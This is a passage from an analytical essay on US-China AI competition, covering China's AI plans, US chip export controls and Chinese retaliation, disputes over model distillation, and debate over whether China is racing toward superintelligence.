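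Made in China 2025, an industrial strategy the State Council issued in May 2015, had even less to do with any one American act. It drew on Germany's Industry 4.0 programme and aimed to raise the Chinese share of core components and materials to 70% by 2025. It covered robots, "intelligent" manufacturing and self-driving cars. Officials worried that Chinese wages were rising and that the most valuable parts of many products still came from abroad, and they would have had these worries even if the United States had not sent Marines to Darwin.

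### AlphaGo and the plan of July 2017

In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google's London laboratory DeepMind, beat the South Korean champion Lee Sedol at Go, a board game that originated in China. Ding recounts that two professors who advised on the State Council's AI plan called this a "Sputnik moment" for Chinese officials, a reference to the 1957 Soviet satellite that shocked Americans into spending more on science. Chinese internet searches for "artificial intelligence" peaked for the year just after the match. When AlphaGo played China's own champion, Ke Jie, in May 2017, the authorities stopped Chinese outlets from covering it live.

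The PLA was impressed as well. Kania writes that this game influenced its thinking about AI more than any war did. Officers and military scholars held a workshop on the match in April 2016, and some concluded that a machine that could plan in Go might one day help plan a battle.

DeepMind built AlphaGo for research and publicity, so the match was not a US government action against China. It affected Chinese officials because it suggested that China was behind. The fear of falling behind can arise without hostility, although it is probably stronger when the country ahead is also a military rival.

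The State Council issued the New Generation AI Development Plan sixteen months later. By 2020 Chinese AI was to match that of the most advanced countries, by 2025 it was to lead in some fields, and by 2030 China was to be the world's main centre of AI innovation. The plan also set a target for the core AI industry's output at each stage, rising from 150 billion yuan in 2020, about ten times Ding's figure for 2017, to a trillion yuan in 2030.

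The plan called AI "a new focal point of international competition" and listed defence among its uses, but it gave much more attention to the economy and to governing China. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Beijing's AI Strategy* highlights "smart courts", which would automate work from collecting evidence to the trial, and software to forecast what the public would demand of the government. The plan also described AI's role in keeping society stable as "irreplaceable". Ding concludes that economic benefit was the main immediate reason for China's push into AI.

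### Were the White House reports a model?

The Obama administration published three reports on AI in late 2016, including a research strategy and a report on automation and jobs. Allen and Kania (2017), in *China Is Using America's Own Plan to Dominate the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, compared them with the Chinese plan and found the same main recommendations. Both governments were to spend more on long-term research, work with companies, train more specialists and prepare for risks and social disruption. They thought many of the details also matched, so that a reader might reasonably think the Chinese drafters had worked from the American reports. Kania went further in Business Standard's *As China marches forward on artificial intelligence, US is silent*, calling the American documents "seemingly the impetus" for China's national strategy.

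Ding offers some evidence that the United States influenced the plan. Searches for AI on Baidu, China's main search engine, rose sharply when the first American report came out. In a book on AI strategy, scholars from the internet company Tencent and a government research institute described the United States as the undoubted leader and surveyed its policies in detail. But Ding calls this influence only a reasonable hypothesis, and he warns of "mirror-imaging", the habit of assuming that others interpret events as we do.

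The claim that China modeled its AI plan on the American reports is weaker than its frequent repetition implies, because much of the evidence goes back to Kania and Allen's comparison. Scientists in almost any country would advise their government to fund AI research and train people, so finding that advice in both countries' documents is weak evidence of borrowing. A better test would be whether the Chinese plan resembles the American reports more closely than it resembles the AI strategies of Canada or Japan.

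The dates also suggest that the American reports were not the impetus for China's 2017 AI plan. In 2015 Li Yanhong, the head of Baidu, was already urging the government to fund a national "China Brain" project. Four Chinese agencies issued a three-year plan for AI in May 2016, five months before the first White House report, and a national science plan followed in August. The American reports may have influenced how the 2017 plan was written and how ambitious it was, but Beijing did not get the idea of having a plan from them.

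Even if the drafters did copy the reports, that would not show that American hostility caused the AI competition. The reports contained no threat to China, and a government that borrows another country's research policy is treating that country as an example to follow. Kania's Hoover essay suggests that fear may also have played a part, since the first steps toward an American strategy seem to have increased Beijing's worry about being left behind. In that case, Washington made China more anxious by planning to fund computer science, which critics of the pivot would not ask it to give up.

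### What would have happened without the rivalry

The technical advance that made AI worth competing over came from university research, not from the rivalry between the two governments. In 2012 three researchers at the University of Toronto won an image recognition contest with a deep neural network, a program that learns from examples through many layers of simple calculations. They had trained it on two graphics chips made for video games. That December they auctioned their new company, and Baidu bid for it against Microsoft, DeepMind and Google, which won. Baidu opened its own deep learning institute the next month and a laboratory in Silicon Valley in 2014.

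Chinese companies thus entered the field to compete for customers and talent. New America's *From Riding a Wave to Full Steam Ahead* notes that they had invested heavily in AI well before the government set targets. Kania thinks Baidu's lobbying may have partly shaped later government policy. American companies would later use China as an argument in Washington, but Baidu had commercial reasons to want public money for AI regardless of US policy. Local governments also supported AI. Tianjin announced a $5 billion AI fund a month before the national plan.

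Much of this business was with Americans, and the two countries' AI industries grew closer while their militaries became more suspicious of each other. Kania cites figures showing that investors based in China took part in 641 technology deals in the United States between 2012 and mid-2017, worth $19 billion, with a particular focus on AI, robotics and virtual reality. Microsoft's laboratory in Beijing also trained many of China's leading AI researchers.

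China's wish for technological independence is older still. In March 1986 four senior scientists wrote to Deng Xiaoping that China would fall behind unless it responded to other countries' high-technology programmes, especially President Reagan's plan for a missile shield in space. Deng approved what became the 863 Program, which paid for some of China's early AI research. Reagan's plan prompted this programme even though the shield was not aimed at China and the two countries were on good terms. The United States was then selling China military equipment, and both governments regarded the Soviet Union as the main threat.

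Japan and the United States competed in AI in the 1980s even though they were allies. In 1982 Japan's government began the Fifth Generation project to build computers suited to AI. The United States responded the next year with the Strategic Computing Initiative, a Pentagon programme that funded AI for military uses. So even friendly governments can spend public money on AI because each worries about the other's lead.

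A China on good terms with Washington would probably have done something similar after 2012. It would have had the same companies, the same shock from AlphaGo and some version of the 2017 plan. Military AI would have been less urgent, since neither side would have been preparing to fight the other near Taiwan. Beijing might also have been content to keep buying American chips while its own industry slowly caught up. Even in 2017, after Snowden and the Intel refusal, Chinese AI companies trained their systems mainly on processors from Nvidia, an American firm. That October, China's science ministry announced a project to develop better processors, with Nvidia's M40 chip as the standard to beat.

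## Did chip export controls strengthen the rival they were meant to slow?

Chinese AI companies depended on Nvidia, which gave the United States a way to slow them down, and from 2018 it increasingly used export controls. The controls are the clearest case of action and reaction in AI because both governments announce their measures and the dates are easy to compare. Critics say the controls pushed China to build the industry they were meant to hold back. The controls could also have made Beijing more hostile, whether or not they slowed China down.

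### From one company to a whole country

In April 2018 the Commerce Department barred American companies from supplying ZTE, a Chinese maker of telecoms equipment, for seven years. ZTE had sold equipment with American parts to Iran and North Korea and then broken the terms of a settlement. It depended so heavily on American chips that it halted its main operations within a month. Trump lifted the ban in July, after Xi had asked him to help the company, in return for a $1 billion fine and new managers. The ban punished a real offence and had nothing to do with AI. But Chinese officials had seen one decision in Washington nearly bankrupt a large company, and the president then reverse it as part of a deal.

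The Commerce Department put Huawei on its list of restricted buyers in May 2019. Huawei could still order chips from factories in Taiwan, so in 2020 the department extended its rules to chips that foreign factories made for Huawei with American tools. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that made Huawei's best chips, stopped supplying it that September. Huawei's revenue fell by 29% the next year. *Hard Then, Harder Now* (2025) notes that the press described the company as "crippled" and "decimated".

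The rules of October 2022 covered all of China. They barred sales of chips that exceeded limits on both computing speed and the speed at which chips exchange data with one another. The second limit matters because training a large AI model takes thousands of chips working together. To prevent China from making such chips itself, the rules also restricted sales of machines for advanced chip factories and stopped Americans from working in those factories without a licence. The Netherlands and Japan, which make some of the most important machines, adopted their own restrictions in 2023.

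Nvidia soon designed slightly weaker chips for China that stayed within the limits. The Commerce Department thought these chips offered "nearly comparable" capability for training AI models, according to The Republic of Agora (2025). It tightened the rules to cover them in October 2023. In December 2024 it added high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that keeps an AI chip supplied with data, to the controls.

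Trump's second administration has both tightened and loosened the controls. In April 2025 it halted sales of the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to fit the 2023 limits, and three months later it allowed them again (Becher, *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*). Later that year, after a summit with Xi, Trump said he would permit sales of the much more powerful H200. Under the arrangement that followed in January 2026, described in AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), the Commerce Department considers each application separately, and the United States collects a 25% tariff when the chips pass through on their way from Taiwan to China. The department approved ten Chinese buyers, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance.

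That same month, Congress was considering limits on renting chips to Chinese companies through data centres abroad, and IST's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* concluded that Washington was sending mixed signals. The Commerce Department imposed such limits in November 2026. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a supplier now needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere if it knows the centre will provide Chinese companies with computing power above a threshold. The threshold is equivalent to roughly 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips, far fewer than a company needs to train a leading model. The department's export control bureau, BIS (2026), described the rule as closing a way around the existing restrictions.

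### "As large of a lead as possible"

Three weeks before the October 2022 rules, Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, explained the thinking behind them. He said the United States had followed a "sliding scale", under which it needed to stay only a couple of generations ahead of its competitors. For technologies such as advanced logic and memory chips, he said, it now had to "maintain as large of a lead as possible" (Sullivan, 2022).

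Under a sliding scale, China can buy chips two generations behind the best American ones, so the lag stays constant. If the limit is fixed at the 2022 level, the lag grows with every new generation. Sullivan also named no Chinese concession that would lead Washington to relax the policy.

Beijing therefore had good reason to see it as containment, since banks, carmakers and hospitals, as well as armies, use advanced chips. In the same speech, Sullivan praised the restrictions on Russia, which he said had forced Russia to use chips from dishwashers in military equipment. He called export controls a "new strategic asset" that could harm adversaries. Chinese officials could easily imagine the United States using them against China in a crisis over Taiwan.

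The best defence of the export controls is that narrower ones would not have worked. A chip that trains a model for a bank can also train one for the PLA, and American officials can't inspect Chinese data centres to check how chips are used. This is an extreme form of Jervis's problem of telling offensive from defensive forces. A government that wanted only to keep its chips out of Chinese weapons might still withhold them from everyone in China.

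Biden's officials called their approach a "small yard" with a "high fence", meaning strict controls on a few technologies. Sullivan later said on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution that the plan had been to "compete like hell" while using intensive diplomacy to keep the competition from becoming a conflict. But the US has widened the controls in most years since 2022, so even a Chinese official who accepted Sullivan's account of his motives could not have known where they would stop.

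Lamb (2022) soon discussed the speech in an opinion piece for the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN, alongside Biden's National Security Strategy, which he accused of a Cold War mentality. One opinion piece is weak evidence of what China's leaders thought, and Xi's own charge of "all-round containment" in March 2023 is much stronger evidence.

### China's countermeasures

Several of China's measures came within days of a foreign one.

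| US or allied measure | Chinese measure | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| Huawei added to the list of restricted buyers, May 2019 | Plan for China's own list of "unreliable" foreign companies | About two weeks |
| Dutch limits on chipmaking machines, 30 June 2023 | Licences for exports of gallium and germanium, metals used in chips | Three days |
| US controls on memory and 140 more companies, 2 December 2024 | Ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States | One day |
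| US controls extended to subsidiaries of listed companies, 29 September 2025 | Much wider controls on rare earths | Ten days |

China also investigated American companies. In May 2023, after a security review, it told operators of critical infrastructure to stop buying from Micron, an American memory chip maker. A week after the US issued its December 2024 rules, China's market regulator opened an antitrust investigation into Nvidia.

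The intervals are too short for coincidence, but also too short for Beijing to have designed such complicated measures from scratch. It had probably prepared them in advance and was waiting for an occasion to use them. Phenomenal World's *Great Power Antinomies* (2025) treats the rare-earth controls of October 2025 as a refusal to follow Trump's relaxation on chips. Retaliation is a more likely explanation, because the US had issued its rule on subsidiaries ten days earlier. After Trump and Xi met in South Korea at the end of that month, both governments agreed to suspend these measures for a year. Each side's threat seems to have persuaded the other to back off rather than escalate further.

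China's state funding for chips is harder to attribute to American pressure, because self-sufficiency in chips had been Chinese policy since 2014. The funding did grow, however, with a second national chip fund of about 204 billion yuan in October 2019, five months after the Huawei listing. A third, in May 2024, had 344 billion yuan (about $47 billion), more than twice the size of the first. American pressure cannot account for all of the increase, because China's economy had also grown and the factories it wanted had become more expensive.

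Beijing has also pressed companies to buy Chinese chips, even when Washington would let them buy American ones. In July 2025 Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, said the US was allowing sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to get Chinese developers "addicted" to American technology. The word recalled the opium trade Britain forced on China in the nineteenth century. According to Phenomenal World, Chinese officials quickly told developers not to buy the H20, and a few weeks later the internet regulator banned purchases of Nvidia's chips.

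In October 2026 China proposed its own export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some for models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft would restrict the deployment of certain models overseas but let foreigners use them through websites and apps, and that it exempts technology that is already public. The commerce ministry said that most AI technology would remain freely exportable and that one aim was to prevent misuse. Like American policy, the draft treats AI as something a government should be able to withhold, but it is much milder than the chip rules. China also has less to withhold because its leading companies publish many of their models.

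### How far the controls slowed Chinese AI

The best measure of the controls' direct effect is how much computing power Chinese companies have. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) examined a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia that is among the largest AI data centres in China. They measured the site's cooling units in satellite images to work out how much electricity its computers could use, then combined this with estimates of Huawei's chip sales. They put the site's working capacity at the equivalent of about 81,000 H100 chips. Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Tennessee, has about fourteen times as much.

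The estimate is rough, with a 90% range of 36,000 to 141,000 H100s, or about 3% to 12% of Colossus 2 if the figure for Colossus is right. Comparing single sites may also exaggerate the national gap, since Chinese companies could spread the same number of chips over more places. But production figures also suggest a large gap. Epoch AI, the research group that published the Horinger study, estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, with the computing power of 880,000 H100s. That is less than 4% of Nvidia's output for the year, which is equivalent to 23 million H100s.

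Some supporters of the controls overstate the gap between Huawei's and Nvidia's output. CFR's *China's AI Chip Deficit* argues that even if Huawei increased production a hundredfold by 2027, it would still make less than half as much as Nvidia. On Epoch AI's figures, a thirteenfold increase would bring Huawei to half of Nvidia's 2026 output. Nvidia will make more in 2027, but probably not nearly enough to justify the claim.

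Chinese chip factories were years behind TSMC before 2018, so the controls did not cause the whole gap. But they probably caused most of the shortage, since Chinese companies had the money for Nvidia's chips and would have bought them. In July 2024 DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told a Chinese interviewer that the company's problem had never been money but the ban on advanced chips. Shilov (2026), in *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*, reports that Huawei has put off selling its AI chips abroad because it cannot make enough for customers at home.

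The complaints grew after the rule on foreign data centres. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, summarises reporting by The Information that Moonshot, the Chinese company that makes the Kimi models, had obtained the vast majority of its Nvidia computing power from data centres outside China. This computing power was vital in training its Kimi K3 model. Moonshot has now abandoned a $150 million deal to use Nvidia chips in Indonesia. A researcher at another leading Chinese company said he and many colleagues were considering giving up AI training altogether. People in a hard-pressed industry may exaggerate to reporters, but Moonshot's cancelled deal is a concrete loss.

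Scarce chips have not kept Chinese models far behind. DeepSeek's R1, released in January 2025, came close to the best American models of a few months earlier. Phenomenal World argues that this success counts against the controls either way. If DeepSeek obeyed the rules, it showed that it could innovate without the best American chips, and if it smuggled chips, the rules failed. But DeepSeek could have obeyed the rules and still had chips nearly as good. It said it trained the model underlying R1 on 2,048 of the slightly weakened chips that Nvidia had sold legally until October 2023. R1 is therefore better evidence of the gap in the 2022 rules than of what a Chinese company could do without American chips.

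Trade figures that seem to show the controls failing are weak evidence of China's ability to make advanced chips. CNAS's *Did the U.S. Just Lose Its AI Advantage to China?* (2026) discusses growth of more than 56% in China's trade in AI-related computing hardware in the first half of 2026, which helped to produce record technology exports. But a worldwide boom in data centres also raises demand for the ordinary components and older chips that China was always free to make.

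### What Huawei gained

The case that the controls strengthened China rests mainly on Huawei. Its output of Ascend AI chips nearly doubled, from 800,000 in 2025 to an estimated 1.5 million in 2026. TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026) reports that the latest Ascend chips handle substantial live traffic for one of DeepSeek's models. Running a finished model is easier than training a new one, but Chinese companies are starting to do both on Chinese chips. Meituan, a food delivery company, says it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 of them. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* examines whether that claim is plausible. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* also finds that Chinese chips have begun to power training.

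The controls helped Huawei in much the way a ban on imports would have. Before them, the Chinese government wanted companies to buy Chinese chips, but the companies preferred Nvidia's, which were faster and came with better software. Once they could not count on Nvidia, they had a reason to adapt their programs to Huawei's Ascend chips. Their orders paid for better chips, and their engineers found faults that Huawei could fix. *In the shadow of U.S. export controls* (Ruwitch, 2025) describes a whole industry rushing to free itself from Western control over its technology.

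Huawei, however, had announced its first Ascend chips in October 2018, seven months before the United States added the company to its Entity List. Much of what it has sold since then relied on foreign parts. A teardown of the Ascend 910C, its best chip of 2025, found processor dies from TSMC and memory from South Korea. Huawei had stockpiled and smuggled such parts. Epoch AI estimates that about a third of the chips Huawei makes in 2026 will still use foreign memory, and that with only Chinese high-bandwidth memory, its output could stay at around 1% of Nvidia's until 2028.

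Memory chips show the limits of the argument that export controls make China self-sufficient. China can replace the chips it is denied only if it can buy or build the tools to make them, and the United States and its allies restricted those tools too. Epoch AI expects Chinese factories to remain unable to match the density of TSMC's newest chips until at least the end of the decade. By then China may have made its own version of the most advanced lithography machines, which print circuits on silicon. If it has, the controls will have given Washington about a decade of extra time, but they will also have created a competitor that no longer needs American technology.

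One Huawei executive was more optimistic, saying in August 2025 that Chinese chip companies had largely overcome the American curbs, according to Geopolitechs' *Huawei Executive*. The claim came just after Nvidia reported that it had sold no H20 chips in China that quarter. The executive had an obvious interest in making the claim, and Huawei's later inability to supply foreign customers suggests that it was premature.

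Export controls could strengthen China indirectly by leaving American firms with less money for research and sending more Chinese buyers to local suppliers. Asia Society's *Rethinking the Small Yard, High Fence* relies on a Federal Reserve Bank of New York study, *Geopolitical Risk and Decoupling* (2024), of American suppliers whose Chinese customers came under export controls. These suppliers became more likely to stop dealing with Chinese customers, including ones the controls did not cover. They lost about $130 billion in market value in total. Their profits and employment fell, as did bank lending to them.

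Asia Society goes further, expecting the 2022 controls to cripple American makers of chipmaking machines, but that has not happened so far. In early 2024 China still accounted for more than 40% of sales at Applied Materials, the largest of these companies, because Chinese factories were buying large numbers of the machines the rules allowed.

The effect on Chinese innovation is harder to measure. A researcher might compare the patents of Chinese companies on the American list with those of similar unlisted companies. But the United States tends to list companies because they are doing well, and Beijing tends to support them once they are listed. If their patents increase, the cause could be American pressure, Chinese subsidies or the strengths that got them listed.

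### The dispute over distillation

Chinese companies can also make up for scarce chips through distillation, which means training their models on the outputs of stronger American ones. This takes much less computing power than developing the same abilities from scratch. On 8 September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an "industrial scale", as The Next Web reported in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026).

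Chinese officials had already defended distillation as a standard technique in talks with the Americans in July, according to Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026). Developers everywhere do use it, and it is not in itself illegal. But OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use their models' outputs to build competing models, and a company that does so through disguised accounts is breaking its agreement with them.

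The two sides also disagree about how much distillation matters. An unnamed American official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. The most useful estimate may come from DeepSeek's own researchers. According to Parekh, they said in internal discussions in October that the best Chinese models were three to six months behind the best American ones, and that the gap could widen to nine months if they lost access to distillation completely.

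If Chinese labs keep up partly by copying American models through distillation, their good results do not prove that they can manage without American chips. The chip controls probably also increased the copying, because a company short of chips gains more from a method that saves computing power. The US government then had a new grievance, and in September OpenAI and Anthropic began to police distillation much more aggressively. Chinese researchers told The Information that the two companies now give weaker answers to accounts they suspect of it.

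### Whether loosening the controls reduced the hostility

The H200 licences are a partial test of how severe the damage is. By 2026 Nvidia had replaced the H200's generation of chips twice, so the United States was offering China roughly what the old sliding scale would have allowed. The offer was also valuable, since CFR estimated that three million H200s would give China more AI computing power than its own industry could produce until 2028 or 2029.

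Beijing mostly declined the licensed chips. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion worth of them to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026, and several large Chinese internet companies obtained about 10,000 H200s each. But Beijing withheld approval for large-scale imports, and in November about 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong, according to a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne. An H200 computes at the same speed as an H100, so that stock has more than seven times the computing power of Horinger, or about two-thirds that of all the AI chips Huawei will make in 2026. On 17 November Nvidia said it had stopped shipping the chips and had no current plans to resume.

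By late 2026, Beijing was responsible for some of China's shortage. Chinese companies wanted the chips, but their government gave up a large amount of computing power to reduce dependence on the United States. It may have been protecting Huawei's sales, as many governments would for a favoured company. It may also have doubted that the supply would last, which was reasonable after Washington had stopped and restarted H20 sales within three months.

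Players in Yoder and Haynes's experiment put less trust in cooperation that risked little, which helps explain why the US offer to sell China the H200 did little to reassure Beijing. The sales earned money for Nvidia and the US government, and Lutnick had already described chip sales as a way to keep China dependent, so a hostile United States could have made the same offer.

None of this shows what would have happened if the United States had kept the sliding scale in 2022, before Chinese leaders had watched four years of tightening. That policy was feasible, since it was already in force. China would still have subsidised its chip industry, but its companies would probably have kept buying Nvidia's chips as they did in 2017, and Xi would have had less evidence that Washington wanted to stop China's economy from advancing. American officials would have had to accept that the PLA might train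 its systems on chips only a few years old.

Foreign Affairs' *The Real Stakes of the AI Race* warns of a "snowball effect", in which harsher American controls lead a cornered China to look for leverage elsewhere, possibly over Taiwan. So far China has retaliated mainly with trade measures, and its military pressure on Taiwan long predates the chip rules. But the timing of China's mineral controls leaves little doubt that the chip dispute drew new parts of the economy into the rivalry, including metals the American defence industry needs.

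## Is China racing for superintelligence, or is that an American story?

Some supporters of the chip controls justify them by saying that China is racing the United States to artificial general intelligence (AGI) or superintelligence, and that the winner will dominate the loser for good. AGI means AI that can do most mental work as well as people. Few people dispute that the two countries are rivals in AI, but this race narrative is a much stronger claim. If it is false, Washington has based its policy on a race that Beijing had not entered.

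Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at Cambridge, is one of the leading critics of the narrative that China is racing for superintelligence. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes his essay *The Most Dangerous Fiction*, which concludes that the narrative is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". According to *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025), he finds it plausible that AI will at some point let the leader keep its advantage indefinitely. But he disputes that China is racing for that advantage.

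In April 2026 Ó hÉigeartaigh, Yi-Ling Liu, Coleman Snell and Shakeel Hashim followed this with *When the Chips Are Down*, a paper on how technology companies had used the narrative. Liu's article in Transformer sets out much of the paper's evidence.

### How the narrative spread

Liu dates American fears of losing an AI race to 2017, when China's State Council issued its AI plan. So these fears began as a reaction to a real Chinese document, though some early claims went well beyond it. That year Sam Altman of OpenAI warned American intelligence officers that an "AGI Manhattan Project" was under way in China, and said his company would need billions of dollars in public money to compete. One official later concluded that the warning was a sales pitch.

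Other companies used China to argue against regulation. When the Senate questioned Mark Zuckerberg in 2018 about Facebook's misuse of personal data, he said that restricting technologies such as facial recognition would let Chinese competitors get ahead. Military suppliers cited Chinese competition when seeking contracts. Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, warned a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much on AI as the United States. Scale won a $249 million Pentagon deal in 2022, and the software company Palantir won contracts worth up to $10 billion. The Pentagon's request for AI funding rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024. Lobbying may have helped, but the war in Ukraine gave the Pentagon its own reasons to want more AI.

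The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress created in 2018, gave these warnings official standing. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, chaired it, and Robert Work, the architect of the Third Offset, was vice-chair. Several other members were technology executives. In its final report of March 2021, the commission said that China's "plans, resources and progress should concern all Americans". It recommended a fivefold rise in the Pentagon's AI spending, closer ties between the military and AI companies, and tighter export controls on chipmaking equipment.

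The Biden administration imposed such controls in October 2022. Liu cites WIRED reporting that traces the key work to a few people who had overlapped at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a Washington research group, and the White House science office. One of them, Jason Matheny, had served on the commission. This is good evidence that the commission's ideas reached the government. But the Commerce Department had cut off Huawei before the commission reported, so the race narrative cannot explain the whole policy.

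Before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, most public warnings concerned lost business or weaker armed forces. Afterward, more officials came to believe that AGI was close and that the first country to build it would gain lasting dominance. In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, made its top recommendation a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. Obsolete's *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race* called the commission's evidence "threadbare".

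Even prominent promoters of the race narrative rejected this proposal. In a March 2025 paper, Schmidt, Wang and Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, warned that an American bid to control superintelligence could provoke Chinese retaliation, perhaps a cyberattack (Slashdot, *Eric Schmidt Argues Against a 'Manhattan Project for AGI'*).

### What the narrative achieved

In 2024, opponents of SB 1047, a California bill that would have required safety tests of the most powerful models, warned that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". The warning appeared on a website that the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, but the reason he gave was that it regulated models by their size and cost instead of by how people used them. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri 2025) recounts how supporters of a ten-year ban on state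 AI laws made the same argument about China the next year. The House passed the ban, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. So warnings about China do not always persuade lawmakers, even if many lobbyists in Washington think they do.

The White House was more receptive to the narrative. When the Trump administration invited advice on AI policy in early 2025, OpenAI mentioned China more than thirty times and cited it in support of every proposal, including looser copyright rules for training data. It described the Chinese Communist Party as "determined to overtake us by 2030". The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 opens by declaring that the United States is in a race for global dominance in AI. The plan calls for fewer regulations, faster construction of data centres, more government use of AI, and pressure on states not to pass their own rules. The companies had asked for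 most of this, but a Republican administration might have favoured deregulation anyway.

The Action Plan also changed what winning meant. Several of Trump's advisers did not expect AGI soon. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, said the United States would win if the world ran on American technology rather than China's. The race had been a reason to deny China chips, and it now became a reason to sell chips widely. Nvidia argued for sales on these grounds, while Anthropic argued for stricter controls because it feared China would build powerful AI first. Since the idea of a race can support either policy, it probably doesn't decide between them, but it does make it harder for anyone to argue against racing.

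Some critics in this debate share a funder with the groups they criticise. Liu discloses that Open Philanthropy, a foundation now called Coefficient Giving, is the main funder of Transformer, which Hashim edits, and also funds the Tarbell Center, where she is a resident journalist. The same foundation paid for work at CSET and the RAND Corporation, two research groups that Liu says shaped Biden's approach, and for a fellowship that placed AI specialists in Congress and federal agencies. It also once gave OpenAI $30 million. The paper criticises a network that its authors' funder helped to build, so they don't seem to be protecting that funder. But people who worry about AI risk and want regulation do have a reason to discredit the argument their opponents use most.

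The history shows that many people profited from the race narrative, but they could still have been right about China, since people can profit from real threats too. We need evidence from China to tell whether they were right.

### What Beijing has planned and paid for

China's fullest statement of AI strategy is the AI+ initiative, which the State Council issued in August 2025. It targets more than 70% adoption of AI agents and smart devices by 2027, and more than 90% by 2030. The most urgent aims are to raise growth and cope with an ageing population. Liu points out that the text contains no reference to AGI or superintelligence.

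In the 15th Five-Year Plan, released in March 2026, China pledges to "explore development paths" for general AI. Chinese planners usually attach dates and numbers to their top priorities, as they did in AI+, so this wording suggests interest without much commitment. The Chinese term also translates more directly as "general-purpose artificial intelligence", which is less suggestive than the English term of a machine that crosses a threshold and changes history. In the *People's Daily*, the government's main economic planning body compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet.

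*China isn't racing to artificial general intelligence*, a Wire China article by Ó hÉigeartaigh and the researcher Kristy Loke, reports that most of Beijing's influential advisers doubt AGI is imminent and see current methods as a promising step that probably won't be enough. For *How China Thinks About AI*, Thompson (2026) interviewed a dozen experts, including Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment. Sheehan said that AI is "far and away" the technology Chinese leaders care about most, but that Xi sees it as a way to improve a huge number of industries, while Americans judge each development by whether it brings AGI closer.

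Chinese leaders also want to control how people use AI. In *Inside China's mind on AI*, VandeHei (2026) describes officials as intent on widespread use that they can monitor and steer at every level of the economy. According to The Straits Times' *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (2026), Beijing dismissed American warnings about rogue AI that September as "fearmongering" and worried more that people would use the technology to tear society apart. Leaders with these priorities might want superintelligence if they thought they could control it, but they would have reason to be wary of rushing to build it.

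China's actions are better evidence of its goals than its plans are. Liu argues that a serious state effort to build AGI by American methods would have to concentrate computing power, and Beijing has made no concerted move to do that; China's chips remain spread among competing companies. Beijing also mostly declined the H200 chips that Washington had licensed for sale. If it expected that whichever country built superintelligence first would rule the other, it would probably have taken the chips and worried about Huawei's sales later. The refusal makes sense only if Beijing expects a long competition in which independence matters more than the next year or two.

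Investment points the same way, with some qualifications. Zhipu, one of China's leading AI developers, had raised about $2 billion when Liu wrote, including its stock market listing, while Microsoft alone had put $13 billion into OpenAI. DeepSeek has since raised much more than Zhipu had, with a first outside funding round in May 2026 of 50 billion yuan (about $7 billion), according to The Low Down, a newsletter on Asian technology. The South China Morning Post reports that people had expected the national chip fund to lead the round, but that DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, was the largest backer, with about 20 billion yuan of his own. This doesn't look like a state project, but it doesn't prove that the state was unwilling to pay, because Liang may have wanted to keep control.

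Limited resources may also explain some of the apparent lack of interest. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, told Liu that betting everything on more computing power would make no sense for Chinese laboratories, which have fewer advanced chips and less money. On this view, Chinese developers chose efficiency and adoption partly because they could not follow the American approach. Some would probably try it if chips became plentiful.

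### Chinese companies that want AGI

Several Chinese companies already say that AGI is their goal. The South China Morning Post reports that DeepSeek's founder, Liang, repeatedly told investors in May 2026 that he remained committed to it. The Standard's *Founder says DeepSeek prioritises AGI over profit* cites an account of the same meeting in Yicai, a state-owned business outlet. A leaked document gives a fuller account. It only purports to be a transcript, but these two reports support its main point. According to OODA Loop, Liang says in the document that access to computing power is the main gap between China and the United States.

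Liang may not be typical. ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis* calls him a "genuinely unusual character among China's tech elite". His remarks may also have caused trouble. Fan and Li (2026), in *DeepSeek said to tell backers of funding pause after viral posts*, report that DeepSeek suspended its second funding round days after comments attributed to Liang about US-China competition in AI went viral. The timing suggests that someone found the publicity unwelcome, though it is unclear who or why.

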